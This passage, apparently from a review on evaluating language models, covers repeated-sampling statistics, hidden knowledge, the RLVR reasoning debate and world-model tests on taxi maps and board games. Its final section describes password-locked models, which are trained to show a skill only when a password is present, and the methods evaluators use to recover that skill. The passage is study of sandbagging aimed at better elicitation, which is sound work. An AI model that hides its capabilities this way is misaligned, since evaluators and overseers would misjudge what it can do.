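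As long as the number of tries $k$ is much smaller than $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance that a single try succeeds, ten times as many tries give nearly ten times the chance of at least one success. Once $k$ passes $1/p$, that chance quickly approaches 1.

A model with a 1% success rate does not have the capability in the sense used here, which requires reliable performance. It is still useful to anyone who can recognise a correct answer, since 300 tries will produce at least one about 95% of the time. A programmer can find the correct answer by running tests on each attempt. The extra tries don't help someone who asks for an author's name and cannot check the reply.

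### Correct answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model has stored but does not state. They put about 1,700 questions to each of three small open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model graded the answers. In 56% of cases, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

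They then tested whether the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. They added the true answer to the list of candidates if the model had not produced it, scored every candidate, and calculated

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}.$$

Three of the scores used only output probabilities. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the third was the probability that the model would label the answer correct if asked. The fourth score came from a linear classifier that took the model's hidden state as input, meaning the numbers inside the network as it processes a question and an answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained this classifier to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

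One question asked who produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. It never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The two correct candidates and four wrong ones formed eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by their probability of being generated put three pairs in the right order. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct put five in the right order, but Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 98%. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly.

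Averaged over the three models, $K$ was 40% higher for the classifier than for the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model about four times the size, the gap was 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the true answer never appeared in 1,000 tries, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

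The classifier's accuracy might come from facts it learned during its own training rather than from the model's knowledge. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used different people and things in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words alone, which should have beaten chance on the test questions if the training questions had contained useful facts. These classifiers scored between 49% and 51%, where chance was 50%, while the classifier with access to hidden states scored 64%.

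This is good evidence that the information comes from the model. The classifier had also learned from questions that the model answered correctly at its first choice, so a preference for answers the model readily gives would have ranked the missing answers lower. But 64% is a modest score, and some true answers may have ranked first by luck. A random ranking would put a true answer above ten different wrong ones about one time in eleven, and above a hundred about one time in a hundred.

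An evaluator who sees only outputs would consider each of these questions a reliable negative example. The 3/n bound is correct here, because the model almost never gives the right answer to that prompt. But Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question, so their results do not rule out that another prompt could elicit the fact.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt changes. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They asked 13 models ten questions about each fact and collected eight answers to each question. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues, they used only outputs, which let them include models whose internal workings are not public.

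They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia text that comes just before it. The model either continues the text or answers a question placed after it, without first writing out any reasoning. The text is typically about 100 words long and does not contain the answer. A model knows the fact if it can also answer four questions without that text. Two ask in the order of the article, for example where Oasis first played, and two ask in reverse, for example which band first played at the Boardwalk. If $E$ is the set of two encoding tasks, $Q$ is the set of four questions, and $g(q)$ is the share of answers to $q$ that are correct, then

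- the model encodes the fact if $g(q)>0.5$ for some $q$ in $E$;
- the model knows the fact if $g(q)>0.5$ for every $q$ in $Q$.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 25–34% without reasoning first. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had not encoded. This supports the view that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Reasoning also made correct answers more consistent, so the improvement did not come from a wider variety of guesses.

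Facts from rarely visited pages were harder to recall, although the models had stored most of them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least popular fifth of pages and directly recalled 63% of those it had encoded. For the most popular fifth, it encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 85% of those. Reversed questions were also harder for nearly all the models, but none of the 13 did noticeably worse on them in a multiple-choice version, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

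Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the thresholds Calderon and colleagues chose. One success out of two is enough to count as encoding, while one failure out of four rules out knowing. Their results still show that a run of wrong answers to a bare question can be a false negative. A passage that leads up to the fact without stating it is a reasonable prompt and often elicits the answer.

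Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might be enough to bring out the hidden knowledge reported in *Inside-Out*. This is plausible, but they tested different models on different facts than *Inside-Out* did. Testing the suggestion directly would mean trying new contexts on the questions for which 1,000 samples had failed to produce the answer.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

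An evaluator can also use repeated sampling to estimate how many correct answers a model has yet to give. Suppose the evaluator asks a model 100 times to name a theorem. If every theorem it names appears many times, the model has probably given nearly all the theorems that this prompt will elicit. If many appear only once, there are probably others that the prompt could elicit but that didn't appear by chance.

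The Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, turns this idea into a formula. Suppose that a theorem appears on average $\lambda$ times in 100 answers, and that the number of appearances follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The theorem is then missing from the first 100 answers but present in the next 100 with probability

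$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda}) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda-\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^2}{2!}+\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^3}{3!}-\dots$$

Each term on the right, apart from its sign, is the probability that the theorem appears exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on. If $n_s$ is the number of theorems that appeared exactly $s$ times in the first 100 answers, adding up over all theorems gives an estimate for the number of new ones in the next 100:

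$$n_1-n_2+n_3-n_4+\dots$$

Suppose twelve theorems appeared once, five twice, two three times and one four times, and the other answers were four famous theorems that appeared 25, 20, 13 and 10 times. Two of the famous theorems' counts are odd and two are even, so their terms cancel. The estimate is $12-5+2-1=8$ new theorems.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied KnowSum, a version of this method, to nine language models. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the names against outside databases, merged different names for the same thing, and estimated how many new items would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers.

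The simple formula is useless this far ahead. Its terms become $100n_1$, $100^2n_2$, $100^3n_3$ and so on, with alternating signs, so those for the famous theorems no longer cancel. In the example, the theorem that appeared 25 times would by itself add $100^{25}=10^{50}$ to the estimate. KnowSum uses a smoothed formula that shrinks the terms and ignores items seen more than a set number of times. With that limit at six, one of its standard settings, the first four weights are about 5.8, −14.3, 19.0 and −14.2, and the estimate is 22 new theorems in the next 10,000 answers. If one of the theorems that appeared twice had appeared only once, the estimate would be 42. The real experiments had far more data than this example, but a forecast that far ahead still depends heavily on a few rare items.

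Li and colleagues report that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but 21 of their 36 percentages for theorems and diseases are above 50%. For names containing the word "theorem", Llama 3 70B had produced 84% of its estimated total, GPT-4o 59% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 19%. Including the estimated unseen items can change which model ranks higher. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

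KnowSum estimates what more answers to the same prompt would contain. It found 763 diseases in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and estimated that more answers would add none, but a request for rare liver diseases might still produce new ones. The method also cannot detect facts that a model almost never states, like those in *Inside-Out*, because such facts do not appear among the items seen once or twice. A low estimate of unseen items is therefore weak evidence that a model knows nothing more.

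### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The largest dispute about repeated sampling concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train models to reason. The model writes several solutions to each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Researchers compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before RLVR.

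Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did.

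For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. With one try per problem, the trained model averages 40% and the base model 16%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new kinds of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, they also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that those solutions resembled the ones the base model tended to write. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses solutions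 written by a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries.

#### Lucky guesses

One objection is that a model may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and more tries make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 independent guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that a base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. It proposed a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try as successful only if the answer is correct and another language model judges the reasoning to be correct too. The paper compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on five mathematics benchmarks, and the stricter measure led to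 a different assessment of what the training had achieved than checking answers alone.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five out of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

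Both findings can be true, because one sound solution is enough for a problem to count as solved even if the other correct answers came from luck. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, among solutions with correct answers, the reasoning was worse on problems the model rarely solved. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores when they get many tries, but given the programming results, it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

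#### What a falling score means

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that standard RLVR often lowers success within many tries, but dispute the conclusion. During training a model usually makes only a few attempts at each problem, often eight. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is

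$$1-(7/8)^{256}\approx 1-1.4\times10^{-15}.$$

Further training on that problem can hardly improve this figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which reduces its chances of solving other problems. The total number of problems the model solves could therefore fall even if it learns to solve some new ones.

Chen and colleagues found both effects in a model with 7 billion parameters. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early in training, while other problems stopped being solvable. Chance could account for some of these changes. Zero successes in 256 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, and a model whose success rate stayed at 0.5% would have a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256 tries. Chen and colleagues analyse this kind of noise in an appendix.

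Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained the model only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed, and it then solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did on two difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised the share of 2025 AIME problems solved within 256 tries from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of thirty. On the other three benchmarks, the share stayed the same or rose by less than half a percentage point.

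It is less clear that this training taught the model anything new. When all eight attempts are wrong, training makes those solutions less likely and shifts the probability to other solutions that the model could already have produced. Yue and colleagues could reasonably describe this as bringing out what the model could already do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers a way to reconcile the two views. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time. None of the steps is new to the model, but it can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before.

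#### The dispute in 2026

Work published in 2026 does not support a single answer for all kinds of training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that RLVR helps on problems where the model's most common answer is already correct and hurts on problems where the correct answer is present but rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reported higher success rates than the base model's at both one try and 256 tries, in three model families. Its method includes teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the gain may come from the teacher, as in distillation. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that RLVR changed which answers the model produced but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

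The disagreement is partly about what it means for a solution to be absent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that methods of this family cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But the formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every solution is possible in principle. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, but argue that their results matter because the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 tries. They and Chen and colleagues also used a top-p of 0.95, which excludes some rare solutions altogether. Any claim that a solution is absent from a base model therefore needs to specify the number of tries and the sampling settings.

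Yue and colleagues' measurements hold up well for the standard training they studied, and Chen and colleagues reproduced the decline. But the measurements do not establish the stronger conclusion that RLVR cannot extend what a model does in practice. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it is a weak basis for predicting what longer training can do for the largest models.

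### Requiring every try to succeed

An evaluator can also repeat a question to find out whether a model always gets it right. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ tries succeed is $p^k$. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in this way on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants.

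The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded at least once on every group. When the test required consistent success, their average fell to 86%, with individual scores between 80.5% and 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

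These percentages do not measure how often the models fail at simple tasks in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues designed the test to find weak spots. They built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and selected those where a failure would look especially absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

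A wrong answer from one of the best models on this test is usually weak evidence that the model cannot answer the question, since the same model often succeeds on another try or on a close variant. A few correct answers are also weak evidence that the model is reliable. The 3/n calculation works for successes too, but it is a poor approximation for very small numbers. Under the exact formula, four correct answers out of four are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% on that question. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

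## Models trained on worlds with known rules

Researchers can rarely check a language model's answers about medicine or history against a complete list of acceptable answers. Some avoid this problem by training small models on artificial worlds, such as board games and street maps, where a short program can mark every output as valid or invalid. They can then compare the rules that a model's outputs imply with the true rules. The program can show that a chess move is illegal, but concluding that the model lacks some piece of knowledge requires a further inference. In one case, researchers have checked that inference by looking inside the model.

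### Worlds as finite automata

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study worlds that can be described by a finite automaton, the kind of machine that recognises Angluin's regular sets. For each state and symbol, the automaton's table either gives the next state or marks the symbol as forbidden. On a street map, the states are intersections and the symbols are compass directions. A direction is forbidden if no street leaves the intersection that way. The current state alone determines which sequences of symbols are allowed next, so two drivers at the same intersection can make the same trips from there, however they arrived.

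A model has recovered the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the same continuations as the automaton. Vafa and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to being right about every possible next symbol. Their example of cumulative Connect-4 shows that a model can be right about nearly every next symbol without coming close to recovering the rules.

In this game, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row does not end the game. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. Consider a program that ignores the board and picks each column with probability 1/7. If a column has room for 1,000 disks, it can hold any number from 0 to 1,000, so the share of boards with no full column is

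$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

Every move is legal on those boards. The program therefore makes legal moves in over 99% of states without any information about the board.

### Measuring whether a model tells states apart

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, there is a sequence that one state accepts and the other rejects. That sequence may be long. Suppose two Connect-4 boards differ only in the first column, which has room for 400 more disks on one board and 401 on the other. The shortest sequence that separates them is 401 disks in that column, so a test of only the next move cannot tell them apart.

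Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between states $q_1$ and $q_2$ as the set of shortest sequences that separate them, meaning each sequence that $q_1$ accepts and $q_2$ rejects, provided that both states accept all its shorter prefixes. They use the boundary to define two measures.

The compression measure tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state, as it should. A pair of routes scores 0 if the model accepts some continuation after the first route but not after the second, and 1 otherwise.

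The distinction measure takes routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ to two different states. Let $B$ be the true boundary between the states and $\hat B$ the boundary implied by the continuations that the model accepts. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{sequences in } B \text{ that the model accepts after } s_1 \text{ but not } s_2}{\text{all sequences in } B},$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sequences in } \hat B \text{ that are truly valid after } s_1 \text{ but not } s_2}{\text{all sequences in } \hat B}.$$

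One board small enough to work through by hand has two columns, left (L) and right (R), that each hold two disks. Suppose a model treats a column as full only when the last two disks played both went into it.

- For compression, compare the openings LR and RL, which both leave one disk in each column. The model accepts LL after LR, because LRLL never has three L's in a row. It rejects LL after RL, because RLLL does. The pair scores 0. (In fact LL is illegal after both openings, since the left column has room for only one more disk.)
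- For distinction, compare LR with LL, which fills the left column. The true boundary contains two sequences that are valid only after LR, namely L and RL. The model handles L correctly, but it accepts RL after both openings, because in LLR the two L's are no longer the last two moves. Recall is 1/2. The model's own boundary contains only L, which belongs there, so precision is 1.

A model that accepts every move on every board would score 1 on compression and 0 on distinction recall, so neither measure is informative without the other.

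### The Manhattan taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated three sets of training routes: 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, 31 million shortest paths with simulated traffic delays, and 91 million random walks. Each example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. For each set, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without giving it the map.

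All three models did well on the usual tests. Their preferred next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from the network's internal state in 91–99% of cases. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path. The new measures gave different results.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
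|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The result depends heavily on how many turns ahead the test covers. The random-walk model's compression score is perfect when the test covers only the next turn, but 0.50 when it covers whole continuations.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. A program traced 6,400 generated routes, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street when a route contained an illegal turn. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. As a control, they randomly changed turns in valid routes, as often as the model made mistakes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that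 the model was "very far from recovering the true street map", and that its errors were not just occasional slips in copying a correct map.

They then tested what happens when a driver has to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
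|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 40 moves, so a 1% chance of replacing each move affects about a third of routes. Nearly a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make it fail. The random-walk model was far more robust, but with a 75% chance of replacement per move, its success rate fell to 51% when the replacement was always the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

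### Training on random games and on expert games

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where they tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both had performed well on the usual tests. The synthetic-game model scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall, while the championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers substituted random legal moves 10% of the time, the synthetic-game model still completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship model.

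One likely reason is that expert games leave out most legal moves. A model trained only on these games gets no examples of illegal moves or of foolish legal ones, so it has little basis for telling them apart. The games fit more than one set of rules, as in Gold's model of learning from positive examples.

Results from chess complicate this explanation. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models on random and expert games and had an adversary play White against each one. On each turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. In ordinary test games, the models trained on the larger datasets had made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. Against the adversary, a model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games, while one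 trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did so in about 39%.

The second model looked sounder partly because it steered games toward positions like those in its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity began each game with 60 random legal moves, the adversary's success rate against it rose to 86%. Training on expert games can therefore make a model look more reliable than training on random games does, as long as the test stays close to the training data. All 24 models sometimes made illegal moves.

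### How much depends on the scoring

The chess test has a practical advantage, because it looks only at the move a model actually makes. The compression and distinction measures need a definition of which continuations a model accepts. A transformer gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a move as accepted if its probability was above 1%. They also tried other thresholds on a smaller sample, with these results for the random-walk taxi model:

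| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They consider their conclusion stable because no threshold gives a perfect score on all three measures. That is correct, but a model that scores 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 has recovered much of the map. The table also gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 1% to one of 0.01%.

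The compression test is also strict. It samples 30 continuations from one route and fails the pair if any of them falls below the threshold when it follows the other route. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below the threshold, about half of all pairs would fail. A model could therefore have a compression score of 0.50 even if it treats the two routes alike nearly all the time.

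Some of the shortfall came from too little training. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk model on one pass through its data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used six passes, because performance was still improving after one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and, with detours at 75% of steps, produced valid routes 85% of the time. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 on compression and produced valid routes 95% of the time.

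Training longer on shortest paths did not help. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained on shortest paths for 30 passes and obtained nearly the same scores as the original study: 0.11 on compression, 0.21 on distinction recall, and 69% valid routes with 1% detours. Changing the training objective raised the compression score only to 0.14.

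### Looking inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk model. They could read the current intersection from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. For 99.4%, the internal representation of the intersection also gave exactly the right set of legal moves. Another classifier predicted where a legal move would lead in 89% of cases, even for intersections left out of its training.

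A model does not always use the information that a classifier can read from it. Balogh and Jelasity could read the chess board from their models, but found little connection between that board and the moves the models chose. Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested the taxi map by editing it. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they changed the model's internal position to another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the right move for the new position in most trials.

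The illegal turns came instead from overlap between the model's representations of more than 4,500 intersections, which share a small part of the network's internal space. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map.

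This explains why the control in the original study was misleading. It ruled out random copying errors, which are spread evenly over a route. It did not rule out a correct map, because a model that has one can still lose its place and make mistakes in particular situations.

The compression failures also had a different cause. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's internal position was correct at the end of both routes. The errors arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout raised the score from 0.52 to 0.69, and raised success on a version of the detour test from 63% to 72%.

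The original conclusion holds up much better for the two shortest-path models. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the next intersection after a legal move in only 24% and 12% of cases, compared with 89% for the random-walk model. Both models contained some information about the direction of the destination, but no accurate record of which streets connect.

Illegal turns and low compression scores led to a sound conclusion about two models and a wrong one about the third. The outputs showed that the random-walk model is unreliable on long routes with many detours, but they could not show whether it lacked a map or had one and kept losing track of its position. These defects have different remedies. The distinction scores of 0.99 and 1.00 hinted that it had a map, since it is hard to see how a model without one could have scored so high.

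### From predicting planets to predicting forces

A model may also follow the rules of its world in one task but not in another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this by giving a trained model a little data from a new task and examining how it generalised. If the model relies on the true state of the world, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state, and usually differently when they lead to different states.

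Their main example was a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each sample, and three of the formulas did not involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

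This is good evidence that the model did not carry Newton's law over to the new task. It is weaker evidence about what the original model contained, because further training on a small amount of data may fail to use something the model already had.

In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to group together different boards with the same legal next moves. When they trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. They took this as a sign that the models had learned only enough of the board to choose a legal move. The taxi model is a reason for caution here too, because it also gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal moves, yet it distinguishes nearly all of them. The grouping also helps it avoid illegal moves, because when it mistakes one intersection for another, a move that is legal at the wrong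 one is usually legal at the right one.

### Larger and general-purpose models

Size alone does not remove the problem. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, 97% of the routes from a much narrower random-walk model had no illegal turns, compared with 92% for the original model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Their internal maps were about equally good, but the smaller model lost track of its position a third as often.

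General-purpose language models are harder to test this way because nobody can write down the complete rules for ordinary conversation, and companies often withhold the token probabilities that the measures require. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems by using puzzles about how three people can sit in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that the clues still allow. The researchers gave eight language models two different sets of clues with the same implications and asked whether a further clue was possible.

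GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. Within the Llama 3 family, the larger model had a recall of 0.57, compared with 0.23 for the smaller one. These scores are based on the models' stated verdicts, so they reflect both knowledge of the puzzle and skill at judging clues. A model fails a compression item if it contradicts itself on even one of five further clues.

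The 2025 study included a small test of three stronger models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Ten values are enough to fit Newton's law, because only the distance varies within one solar system. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not mention gravity. The result shows that the models did not recognise the law in unlabelled numbers, but not how they would do if the prompt named the quantity.

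Other evidence suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how much guidance a model gets. *From Word to World* (2025) tested how well language models predict what happens next in text-based simulations. In SciWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 57% to 73% when the prompt included three examples. Open models trained on records from the simulation reached 98%.

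## Models trained to hide a skill

Password-locked models are trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use them to test elicitation methods, because they know the model has the skill and can measure how much of it each method recovers without the password. They cannot do this with an ordinary model, where a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill.

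### How the lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. They started from open models with about 7 billion parameters and trained each one further on one task to make a strong version. They then trained a locked model to imitate the strong version when the password was present and a much weaker model when it was absent. Because the password was a sentence with no information about the task, it counts as a reasonable prompt, and the locked model therefore has the capability.

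The main experiments covered four tasks:

- writing programs for 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve
- solving 12,500 mathematics problems
- writing critiques that explain the mistake in a faulty program (3,726 cases)
- answering 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

The score with the password shows how much there is to find. A natural measure of success is the share of the gap that an elicitation method closes:

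$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{score without password}}{\text{score with password}-\text{score without password}}$$

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 74% after elicitation, recovery is 90%. Recovery can slightly exceed 100% when the model scores higher after elicitation than with the password.

### What a few demonstrations recover

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, going over the same few examples many times. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. A solved programming problem contains many tokens that show what a good answer looks like, whereas a multiple-choice answer is one letter, which the model can memorise without changing how it answers other questions.

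The locked model's critiques improved quickly but never reached the score it got with the password, however many reference critiques it was given. The strong version had learned to write critiques by reinforcement learning and was better than a model trained only to copy the references. When the demonstrations came from the strong version, the locked model came very close to its score with the password.

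After fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. A score after fine-tuning can therefore understate a model's skill when the model is more capable than whoever wrote the demonstrations.

### Learning from scores alone

When good demonstrations are not available but a program can check answers, an evaluator can try reinforcement learning. One method that Greenblatt and colleagues used, expert iteration, has the model answer 640 problems, keeps the 64 best answers, trains the model on them and repeats the process. This depends on the locked model sometimes being right by itself. If it is right 10% of the time, a round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. If it is right 0.1% of the time, the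 chance that a round produces no correct answer at all is

$$0.999^{640}\approx 53\%,$$

and a round with one correct answer also trains the model on 63 wrong ones.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and critiques when the locked model's visible performance was good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves the problems. Training first on a few medium-quality demonstrations often helped, because it gave the model some correct answers to build on.

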